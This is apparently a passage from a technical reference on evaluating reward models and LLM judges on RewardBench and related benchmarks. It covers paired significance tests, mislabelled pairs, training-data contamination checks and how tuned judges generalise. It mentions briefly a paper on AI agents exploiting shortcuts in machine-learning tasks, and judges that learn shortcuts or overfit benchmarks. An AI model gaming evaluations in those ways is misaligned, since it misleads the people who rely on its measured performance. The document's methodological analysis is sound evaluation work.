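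The net gain alone doesn't determine whether an improvement is statistically significant. In the running example, the judge makes 21 fewer errors on Chat Hard. It could have fixed 45 pairs and broken 24, for a statistic of 6.4, or fixed 80 and broken 59, for 3.2. Both cases give the same score, but only the first passes the 5% threshold. In the second case, the judge's verdict changes on 139 pairs, nearly a third of the section, which may matter to a team even if the average is fine.

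When few verdicts change, an exact version of the test is safer. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. For 15 against 5 the exact p-value is 0.04, so the conclusion still holds. On Chat, removing 20% of the errors means fixing two pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.5 even if no other pair breaks, so Chat can't confirm even a real improvement of that size. The judge would have to fix six of its eleven errors without breaking any pair to pass the 5% threshold.

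McNemar's test counts all pairs equally, so it suits a subset better than the weighted total. For the total, a team can use the bootstrap, which resamples pairs at random from each subset, with replacement, up to the subset's original size. The team keeps both evaluators' verdicts on each drawn pair together and recomputes the difference in totals. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a paired interval.

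All this requires the verdict on every pair, which a published total doesn't provide. But Lambert and colleagues released their models' scores for every text in the benchmark, so a team can make a paired comparison with those older reward models without rerunning them.

### Training runs and repeated judgments

A paired test compares two particular evaluators, so it can't by itself show that one training method is better than another. Training with the same recipe but a different random seed, which changes such things as the order of the training data, produces a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues discount a gain of 0.1 points in one of their experiments because it may be due to the randomness of training. They also trained reward models on three subsets of data chosen to be alike and found differences of up to 0.6 points. Those figures are averages over several benchmarks, and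 a score on RewardBench alone could vary more.

Training with each recipe several times helps separate a real improvement from run-to-run variation. Suppose the total RewardBench score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points for both the old and new recipes. With one run of each, this variation gives the difference between them a standard error of 0.57 points, so a gain of 0.5 points is weak evidence that the new recipe is better. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.25 points. A team that can train only once can still report that its new evaluator beats the old one, but it can't attribute the gain to the recipe.

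An LLM judge that samples its reasoning at random may reach different verdicts on the same pair, a source of variation that reward models don't have. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* accounts for this by running most experiments with five seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. That standard deviation measures only the judge's inconsistency. Judging the same 358 pairs five times doesn't reduce the sampling error from having only 358 pairs, so using all 1,790 verdicts as the sample size in the standard error formula gives an interval that is far too narrow.

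Comparing a single judgment with a majority vote is also misleading, because voting can raise a judge's score without any change in training. In the table by Liu and colleagues, the judge J1-Llama-8B scores 59.2% on a benchmark of objectively correct answers with a single verdict and 61.9% with the majority of 32 verdicts, a gain of 2.7 points.

### Wrong labels and the real ceiling

If some labels are wrong, an evaluator with perfect judgment scores below 100%. The older test sets in Prior Sets are an extreme case. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on such sets has a ceiling of 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed so often. The four main sections are much cleaner but also contain errors.

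Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in RewardBench and six other benchmarks by comparing the verdicts of 114 models. On a normal pair, stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker ones, so the label may be wrong if they agree less often. The method fits two curves to each pair, one in which agreement approaches 100% as models get stronger and one in which it approaches zero. It flags the pair if the second curve fits better.

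| Section | Pairs examined | Pairs flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 280 | 26 | 9.3% |
| Chat Hard | 443 | 41 | 9.3% |
| Safety | 583 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | 0.3% |

The paper's percentages for Chat and Chat Hard are higher, at 13% and 10%, because they exclude pairs the method could not use, mostly those on which all the language models agreed. The number of pairs examined is also smaller than the number in each section.

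Some of the errors are obvious. In a Chat Hard pair about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen answer claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. In a Safety pair, the chosen answer refuses to help the user draft a legal notice to a neighbour about a fence. In a Reasoning pair, the task is to round an average to the nearest integer, but the chosen program always rounds down. In other flagged pairs, neither answer is clearly better, as with two acceptable slogans for an environmental charity.

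A flagged label may still be correct. Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 used the arguments of several strong models to judge the labels, and found 81% of the flagged ones to be wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. But the strong models may share a bias, and the method also flags questions so tricky that strong models give the same wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat their flags as a list of pairs for people to check.

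Auditors also disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. One AI arbitrator confirmed 191 wrong labels among 8,552 pairs. At least two of three arbitrators confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The arbitrators differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

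By a rough calculation, an evaluator that disagreed with every flagged label in RewardBench and got everything else right would score about 91% on Chat and Chat Hard, 97% on Safety and nearly 100% on Reasoning, for an overall score of about 95%. If half of the flagged labels are correct and the evaluator agrees with those, its overall score would be about 97%. The record is 97.8%, which is higher than both.

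An evaluator can score above the honest ceiling if it agrees with wrong labels. FsfairX made only two errors on Chat, so if the 280 pairs examined are all among the benchmark's 358, it must have agreed with at least 24 of the 26 flagged labels. It might simply prefer the same kinds of answers that were labelled as better. All the Chat pairs that Land and Bikel reviewed by hand came from AlpacaEval, and several of the chosen answers are longer but worse. Another reward model, listed as Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels across the preference benchmarks, against 38% for comparable reward models. One possible reason is overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

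The last few points on Chat and Chat Hard may therefore not be worth having. An evaluator that gets better at spotting factual errors could lose points on flagged pairs and gain as many on others, leaving its score flat.

### What to report

For each subset, a team should report the accuracy before and after tuning, the number of errors left, and how many pairs the tuning fixed and broke. For the total and the four sections, it should also report the difference with a paired 95% interval, and how many training runs and judge samples the figures are based on. In the example, "Chat Hard: 105 errors before, 84 after, 45 fixed, 24 broken" fits on one line and is more useful than "+1.85 on RewardBench".

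Saturated subsets are still worth keeping because they can show damage, even though they can't show improvement. In the example, the judge gets 347 Chat pairs right and 11 wrong. If tuning made it get 25 of those 347 wrong and fixed none of the 11, accuracy would fall from 97% to 90%, a drop too large to mistake for noise.

Such losses do happen. In the results that *S2J* lists, another tuned judge, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, scores 16 points higher than the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chat Hard but 3.4 points lower on Chat, a net loss of about twelve Chat pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* includes a saturated dataset of short factual questions, which are easy for the baseline judges, mainly to check that its new tools do no harm.

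A saturated subset is therefore more useful as a separate check for regressions than as a quarter of an average. If it shows a drop, someone should read the pairs where the verdict no longer matches the label before blaming the tuning, because some of those labels may be wrong. Reading a dozen pairs takes less than an afternoon.

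## Checking whether training data overlaps with the benchmark

A judge's gains may not show against other evaluators on RewardBench if those evaluators were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark. RewardBench has been public since March 2024, and many of its prompts were available earlier. An evaluator trained on some of those prompts, or on close variants, may score higher than it would on unseen pairs, which puts a judge trained on other data at a disadvantage. Overlap can also reduce the measured gain in a before-and-after comparison, because an untuned model that already gives some of the right verdicts has less room to improve.

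Training on a whole benchmark can raise a model's score on it considerably. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on six reasoning benchmarks after tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after tuning on 15,000 clean examples. The best-known case of contamination in reward modelling was much milder, because the training data shared the benchmark's prompts but had different answers to them.

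### The Skywork dataset

In September 2024, Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a set of 81,973 preference pairs selected from seven public datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8.

About a third of the pairs (27,785) came from the Magpie Ultra dataset. In the Magpie method, a chat model receives an empty chat template, fills in a request that a user might make, and then answers it. For Magpie Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the requests and several answers to each. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers in each pair.

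Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, found that many prompts made up by Llama were not new. In a GitHub post, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert (natolambert) suggested that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, so the model reproduced them when it had to invent a request. The exact route is unknown, but Meta could have done this without using a benchmark, since some LLMBar prompts, for example, come from Alpaca, a popular training set.

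### How the n-gram check works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Lambert's script looks for n-grams that a benchmark prompt and a training prompt have in common:

1. It collects the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and the opening user message of each training pair, taking one source dataset at a time.
2. It breaks every prompt into all its runs of 7 to 13 words. The software library it uses ignores capital letters, punctuation and one-character words by default.
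3. It compares each benchmark prompt with each training prompt and counts the runs they share.
4. It flags the training prompt if the count is above zero.

A single shared run of seven words is therefore enough. Longer shared passages get much higher scores, because they contain many shorter runs. For an unbroken passage of L words, with L at least 13 and no repetition, the score is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63$$

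Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. The longest is a request to play a kind of 20 Questions about the user's personality. Matches of these lengths are copies, but a score of 1 could come from a stock phrase such as "write a function that takes a list of integers".

The script found 673 matches among the RewardBench prompts. Grouped by the parts of the benchmark, Lambert's counts are:

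| Part of the benchmark | Matches | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
| PRM Math | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Code | 297 | 984 | 30% |

The code matches probably come from only about 50 problems, since each problem appears in six programming languages. The published script also counts a benchmark prompt again if it matches a second source dataset, so the number of distinct prompts may be below 673.

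If the untuned judge in the earlier example had memorised the correct verdict on every matched pair, the overlap would raise its total score by roughly 1.1 points at most. Nearly half of that gain would come from Chat Hard. The many matches in mathematics and code would add only 0.3 points, because the judge already gets most of those pairs right. Still, 1.1 points is more than half of the 1.85 points that the judge gained from tuning.

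### What version 0.2 removed

Skywork AI responded by deleting the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs in version 0.2. Liu and colleagues ran the same script on both versions and on two other popular preference datasets.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
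| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Version 0.2 has 92% fewer flagged training prompts, but the number of matched benchmark prompts fell by only a third. The remaining matches come from the other source datasets, and the team thinks they are probably benign. Preference 700K has more matches than either version, and ArmoRM, the best model in the 2024 RewardBench paper, was trained on it. Singling out the Skywork models as contaminated would therefore be unfair.

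Whether training data counts as clean also depends on which benchmarks a team plans to use. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting biases in reward models, started with 77,004 pairs from version 0.2. It removed any pair that had a prompt from its evaluation benchmarks or shared a run of 13 words with them, leaving 66,850.

Retraining on version 0.2 did not lower the scores:

| | 8B, version 0.1 | 8B, version 0.2 | 27B, version 0.1 | 27B, version 0.2 |
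|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Total | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Scores improved in both models on Reasoning, the category with by far the most matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs had preference labels that conflict with RewardBench's. That is plausible, since Magpie Ultra's labels came from ArmoRM and its answers differed from the benchmark's. Training on a prompt with one pair of answers doesn't teach a model which of two other answers to it is better.

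But these results don't show that removing overlap improves a reward model. The totals rose by only 0.5 and 0.6 points, about one standard error, and each version had only one reported run. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues later averaged scores across seven benchmarks and found the 8B model one point worse with version 0.2 and the 27B model 0.7 points better. This overlap probably had little effect in either direction.

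The 2024 paper also reports higher scores for two unreleased models, 96.8 for a 27B model and 95.5 for an 8B one. These are easy to mistake for results on the cleaned data. The team first used manual inspection and several language models to reduce the 80K set to 66,000 pairs. Training on these gave 96.3 and 94.9. The team then reached the higher scores by adding 20,000 pairs from Magpie data that it had previously discarded. Liu and colleagues report no overlap check for either set, and the added pairs come from the same family of datasets as the original overlap. They also say the scores may reflect overfitting, so 96.8 should not be treated as the score of a competing model trained on clean data.

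### OpenReward and its rivals

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a result in *OpenReward* much like the one this reference is about. They trained a judge on 27,000 synthetic pairs to search sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers before comparing two long answers. For each pair, a language model answered the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once without. They used the answer written with the document as the chosen one.

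On in-domain tests, two versions of the OpenReward judge averaged 86.9% and 89.6%. RM-R1, a judge that reasons without searching, reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs. On RewardBench, OpenReward's lead over its rivals was smaller than on the other benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues compared the training sets with RewardBench's test cases and found substantial overlap for RM-R1 and for JudgeLRM, another reasoning judge, but only minimal overlap for OpenReward. They conclude that OpenReward's score comes from generalisation, not memorisation.

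Overlap may well have helped the rivals, but measuring how much would require scoring all the judges again without the shared cases. Based on the Skywork models, the effect could be close to zero.

There are other reasons to expect a smaller gain on RewardBench. By the paper's count, the benchmark's answers are about a sixth as long as those in OpenReward's training data. Searching Wikipedia is unlikely to help a judge find a bug in a program. The in-domain tests also suit a judge with search tools unusually well, because the better answer is the one written with access to a document.

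OpenReward's lead over RM-R1 was also smaller on UltraFeedback, a set of varied prompts with several answers each, where OpenReward scored 75.2% and RM-R1 68.9%. So overlap with RewardBench is probably not the whole explanation.

### Relatives of the test data

Training data can resemble RewardBench without sharing any of its prompts. The Skywork data, for instance, includes 6,709 safety pairs from WildGuardMix, whose answers come from eight models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Dolphin. The answers in RewardBench's Refusals subsets also come from GPT-3.5 and Dolphin, and in both datasets the chosen answers to harmful prompts are refusals. A reward model trained on these pairs could do well on the Refusals subsets by learning to give Dolphin's style lower scores, and a check for shared prompts would not detect this.

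Prompts from a common source can have a similar effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper about AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists several ways information about a test can reach a model. Training examples may share a source with the test examples, nearly duplicate them, or come from a dataset derived from the benchmark. Training on a competition problem from MATH may make the style of PRM Math's reference solutions familiar to a model, even if the benchmark uses different MATH problems.

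Sixteen of the top 20 RewardBench models also share a base model or very similar training data. Liu and colleagues trace most of the top models to the first Skywork series and its derivatives, and see little progress in open reward models since September 2024. One related model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 94.4 on RewardBench, almost the same as the 27B Skywork model trained on version 0.2. Over seven benchmarks, however, QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 65.0 and the Skywork model averages 71.2. A team that fails to beat five such models on RewardBench has learnt less than it seems, because all five may have the same advantage.

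Even if the training data contains no benchmark examples, choosing between models by their benchmark scores can leak information about the benchmark. Suppose a team trains eight equally good versions of an evaluator, and their RewardBench totals vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest score will on average be about 0.6 points above the mean of the eight, and that lead would tend to disappear on fresh pairs. Teams routinely make such choices. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench, and the best scored 0.1 points higher than the runner-up.

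If many developers select data, losses and checkpoints in this way, models that suit the benchmark rank higher. *RewardBench 2* may have found evidence of this. It scored many reward models on both versions of the benchmark, and the two scores agreed less closely for outside models than for models trained for the paper. The paper calls this a sign of potential "metric capture" of the first version. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper's own models came from a single codebase and two data mixtures, while the outside models were more varied, and that alone could weaken the agreement.

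### The dispute over Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork AI released its second series of reward models in July 2025. One of them beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the accompanying paper, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did slightly better on one. Within days, Zhilin Wang (2025) questioned whether the gains were real in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Skywork had not released its 40 million training pairs, so nobody outside the team could check them. The improvements were large on every benchmark, even though scores on some of them barely correlate with each other.

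Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is incorrect. The prompts in its knowledge section include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then rescored five Skywork models with 8 billion parameters each.

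| | Version 0.1 (Llama) | Version 0.2 (Llama) | V2 (Qwen3) | V2 (Llama) | V2-40M (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the repeated letters | 58.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 80.5 |
| Without them | 53.0 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| Points lost | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

The top model, which was trained on an extra 14 million pairs, lost more than twice as much as any other and fell behind a related model. Wang concludes that it had overfitted to this template, and that contamination is possible but not proven.

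That seems about right. The section has only 154 pairs, so the top model's drop amounts to 21 pairs and the others' to seven to nine each. All five models got worse, which suggests that the change makes the task somewhat harder even for a model that never saw the template. The top model may also have picked up the format from other training data that resembles JudgeBench. The test gives no direct evidence about RewardBench.

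In the current version of their paper, Liu and colleagues describe two rounds of checks. They first used Lambert's script to remove every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any benchmark. Inspection showed that about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. They later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers, and had a large language model review the matches. They report that none of the newly flagged examples was real contamination.

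This check is much more thorough than the one on the first Skywork dataset, and it makes wholesale copying unlikely. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the language model reviewed only what the word search had found. Wang points out that anyone can have a language model reword a prompt, and that multiple-choice questions can go unmatched if their options are reordered or relabelled.

Wang's broader complaint is that developers can avoid embarrassment by publishing only the finished model, because others then can't search the training data for overlap. A contamination flag on a leaderboard, such as the one Lambert added to RewardBench, could encourage this secrecy. Wang proposes labelling every entry by how much its developers have disclosed, and keeping the data of some benchmarks private. For a team whose RewardBench score has not improved, the lack of a flag on a rival model is weak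 evidence that the rival's training data doesn't overlap with the benchmark.

### What word matching cannot find

Lambert's script cannot match very short prompts. "How can I kill a Python process?" has only five words after the script drops "I" and "a", so it could appear word for word in the training data without producing a match. This may be one reason the script found just two matches in XSTest, whose questions are mostly short.

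A larger gap is that checking the preference data doesn't cover the base model's own training. If Lambert is right about where the Magpie prompts came from, Llama was trained on them before anyone collected preference data. Deleting them from the preference data can't undo that training in a reward model built on Llama. Wang raises a similar possibility for the second Skywork series, where the model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4 points higher on average than one based on the newer Qwen3 8B, with the same preference data. But Llama may be the better base model, and the averages can't distinguish the two explanations.

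Developers rarely publish everything that a base model trained on, so release dates are often the best available evidence of overlap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits the risk by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model, or after it. RewardBench is too old to qualify for any base model released since the spring of 2024. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a fixed benchmark can be absent from training data at release and still end up there later. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the benchmark out, but this works only if developers look for the string and copies of the data keep it.

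### A short checking procedure

1. **Write down the ancestry of each evaluator.** Include the base model and its release date, the preference datasets, and any model that supplied labels or judgments. Count close relatives as one rival.
2. **Run the n-gram check on prompts and answers.** Start with runs of 7 to 13 words, and compare shorter prompts whole. Count distinct benchmark prompts in each subset, and read a sample of the low-scoring matches to see how many are stock phrases.
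3. **Search for paraphrases.** An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, can list the nearest training prompts to each benchmark prompt. A person or a language model can then decide which are really the same question.
4. **Score every evaluator again without the matched pairs.** This is much cheaper than retraining. If a rival's lead shrinks, overlap may explain part of it, although the matched pairs may also differ in difficulty. On the 41 matches in Chat Hard, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about six points, so only a large effect would show.
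5. **Change something irrelevant.** Reword the prompts or remove a fixed instruction, as Wang did, and compare the drop with that of an evaluator whose training data is known.
6. **Keep RewardBench out of development.** Choose checkpoints and settings on a separate validation set, and report how many versions the team scored on the benchmark before picking one.

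## Testing a tuned judge on new formats, questions and answer sources

If lack of room for improvement, noise and overlap don't explain a flat RewardBench score, the remaining explanation is that the judge learnt something that doesn't hold outside its training source. RewardBench can't show what that is, because it changes the questions, the answers, the format and often the standard of judgment at once. Two experiments help to separate these changes. One ran trained judges on each other's tests and found large drops in performance. The other used tests built so that only the answers or only the questions were new.

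### Four early judges on each other's tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four judges that other teams had tuned from small open models. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to choose between two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and Auto-J to do both. Each had come close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on a test built like its training data, but they fell behind on other tests, as JudgeLM's accuracy shows.

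| Test | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test | 82.4 | 84.2 | 1.8 |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2 | 75.8 | 7.6 |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn conversations | 48.7 | 66.9 | 18.2 |
| LLMBar Natural | 62.0 | 93.5 | 31.5 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 23.1 | 64.2 | 41.1 |

GPT-4's scores also fall, so some of JudgeLM's losses come from harder tests. JudgeLM scored 34 points lower on MT-Bench than on its own test, while GPT-4 scored 17 points lower. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's own test, which probably raises GPT-4's score there.

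Tuned judges did better on a new source in a familiar format than the rest of the table would suggest. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM's 69.0%, and Auto-J beat both with 72.2%. But PandaLM scored only 66.4% on JudgeLM's test, 16 points below JudgeLM, so transfer doesn't always work in both directions.

Prometheus did much worse in a new format. When it graded single answers on its own test, its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to grade two answers together, it picked the right one in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test pairs. Huang and colleagues then had it grade each answer in the same pairs separately and compared the grades, which raised its accuracy to 54.2%. The format alone therefore accounted for about 30 points. Prometheus still trailed GPT-4 by about 30 points, perhaps partly because two grades on a five-point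 scale often tie.

The LLMBar results are harder to interpret. All four judges scored below 50% on all four adversarial subsets, where the wrong answer is the more polished one. Huang and colleagues conclude that tuned judges favour superficial quality. But LLMBar over-represents pairs that ChatGPT gets wrong, and an untuned GPT-3.5 scored even lower on the Neighbor subset. The judges were clearly swayed by polish, but tuning may not have caused this.

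The models the judges were tuned from, such as Vicuna and LLaMA, weren't tested, so we can't tell whether tuning raised, lowered or didn't change JudgeLM's accuracy on Neighbor. The comparison with GPT-4 shows only whether a small tuned judge can replace a much larger model, and the judges of 2023 mostly couldn't.

### Do tuned judges become classifiers?

Huang and colleagues claim these failures occur because tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" overfitted to its training data. They kept this claim in the version they published in July 2025.

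To test it, they trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that generated its verdict as text. The second was the same Vicuna with a new output layer that could only return a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and processes text but doesn't generate it.

| Test | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa |
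|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM, accuracy | 72.4 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J, agreement | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 |
| Prometheus, correlation | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa kept up everywhere except on Auto-J's test. It could read only 512 tokens, and many of Auto-J's examples are longer.

These results show that a model can do well on most of these in-domain tests without the general abilities of a large language model, so a high in-domain score is no evidence that a judge still has those abilities. But the results don't show that the large judges work the way DeBERTa does. On LLMBar's GPTInst subset, for instance, DeBERTa scored 42.4%, while the four released judges scored between 17% and 26%.

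The models' agreement with each other is better evidence for the claim. On Prometheus's test, the three new models' grades correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98. If the grades were related only through their match with the labels, the correlation would be about 0.83 × 0.84, or 0.70, so the models must also share many of their errors.

Noise in the labels does not seem to fully explain this, because all three models seem to have missed something real that GPT-4 picked up. GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.74 with the labels but only 0.63 with the models' grades. If the models had missed only noise, which no model can predict, GPT-4's grades would agree with theirs at least as well as with the labels.

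Huang and colleagues also changed the judges' instructions. When asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept their old output format and gave no reasoning first. Telling Auto-J to judge factuality or toxicity changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points on four tests. The researchers take these results as a sign that the judges had lost the ability to follow instructions.

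However, in one of their own tests, telling Auto-J to focus on safety raised its accuracy on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety comparisons, from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it was evidently still using its instructions there. Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence that a judge ignored a prompt, because the judge could have changed many verdicts from wrong to right and as many from right to wrong. Counting the changed verdicts would be a better test.

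### A newer test of the classifier claim

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) includes the missing comparison with an untuned model. Its judges read the log of an AI agent's failed run and had to name the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's makers had created each failure by inserting an error at a known step. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent system, this left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a judge could find the error by looking for the last step with any reasoning.

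Xu and Gao tuned two Qwen models on these logs, with two training runs each. All four resulting judges scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. They then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which removed the trace but left the error where it was. The judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and those with 8 billion lost 31 and 36. Before tuning, the larger Qwen model had lost only 4.5 points from the same change, so the added text alone can't explain the larger losses.

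The 8-billion-parameter judges still scored about 64% and 69% after the change, above GPT-4.1. These scores don't prove that the judges checked the logs properly, because they could also have found the faulty step from its wording. A simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the error in every original log, and its accuracy fell only nine points when the text changed.

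This is strong evidence that tuning can still teach a judge a shortcut, at least when the training data contains such an easy one. Preference data rarely contains a cue that works 99.7% of the time. Not all newer judges fail on unfamiliar tasks, either. In the multimodal experiment described earlier, the judge tuned by reinforcement learning improved on a pairwise format it hadn't been trained on. "Task-specific classifier" reasonably describes some tuned judges, but a team has to test whether it describes its own.

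### Changing only the answers or only the questions

Singh and colleagues designed tests that gave a judge either new answers to the same questions or new questions with answers from the same models. They took the questions from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from each of several models, which fell into two clear groups. On DeepScaleR, weak models such as Gemma 2 9B solved 17% to 26% of problems per attempt, and strong models such as Llama 3.3 70B solved 42% to 50%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the weak and strong test sets differ only in the answers. The researchers left out answers written by the model they were about to tune, since models may favour their own writing.

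They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on about 70,000 DeepScaleR examples, once with weak answers and once with strong ones. They tried SFT, DPO and the two combined. They tuned only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, with 10,000 examples.

Let J_weak be a judge tuned on weak models' answers and J_strong one tuned on strong models' answers. Acc_weak and Acc_strong are their consistent accuracies (correct in both orders) on the two kinds of answers. Four measures compare them:

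$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{BackCompatibility} = \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{CompatibilityShift} = \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$$

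FutureProof measures how an old judge's accuracy changes when it evaluates answers from newer models, and RefreshAdvantage measures how much accuracy retraining on those answers would add. BackCompatibility shows whether the retrained judge can replace the old one for evaluating older models' answers. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old and new answers.

The table gives results for DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data. The first two columns of scores are for the untuned models and the judges tuned on weak answers.

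| Base model | Tuning | Weak answers | Strong answers | FutureProof | Strong answers, retrained | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.79 | 27.76 | −3.03 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.06 | 41.91 | −4.15 | 42.21 | +0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.41 | 33.94 | −5.47 | 40.91 | +6.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | 58.47 | 55.29 | −3.18 | 59.27 | +3.98 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.81 | 29.14 | −4.67 | – | – |
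| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.93 | 41.91 | −4.02 | 43.90 | +1.99 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.41 | 54.86 | −1.55 | 59.15 | +4.29 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | 56.72 | 53.26 | −3.46 | 60.86 | +7.60 |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.75 | 38.03 | −2.72 | – | – |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.49 | 46.57 | −0.92 | 47.70 | +1.13 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.56 | 65.36 | −3.20 | 69.73 | +4.37 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | 71.41 | 65.21 | −6.20 | 71.14 | +5.93 |

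All nine judges tuned on weak answers did worse when judging strong ones, and retraining improved all nine. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, although the paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, which gained 4.4. Retraining did little harm to performance on the old answers, with BackCompatibility ranging from −3.3 to +2.1 points.

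The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so the difference in accuracy between two sets has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The individual drops on MMLU-Pro and the two smallest drops on DeepScaleR could be noise.

### New questions cost more than they seem to

Singh and colleagues also compared new answers to questions from the training data with new answers to unseen questions. The answers came from the same models in both cases:

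$$\text{QuestionGen} = \text{Acc}_{\text{unseen}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{seen}}$$

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 tuned judges did worse on unseen questions, and the average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B tuned on strong answers with the combined recipe. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 judges also did worse.

Harder questions don't explain this, because the untuned models scored almost the same on both sets of DeepScaleR questions, with an average difference of 0.3 points. The tuned judges must have learnt something about the particular questions. For example, they may have memorised some of the correct final answers, which would help them judge any new answer to the same question.

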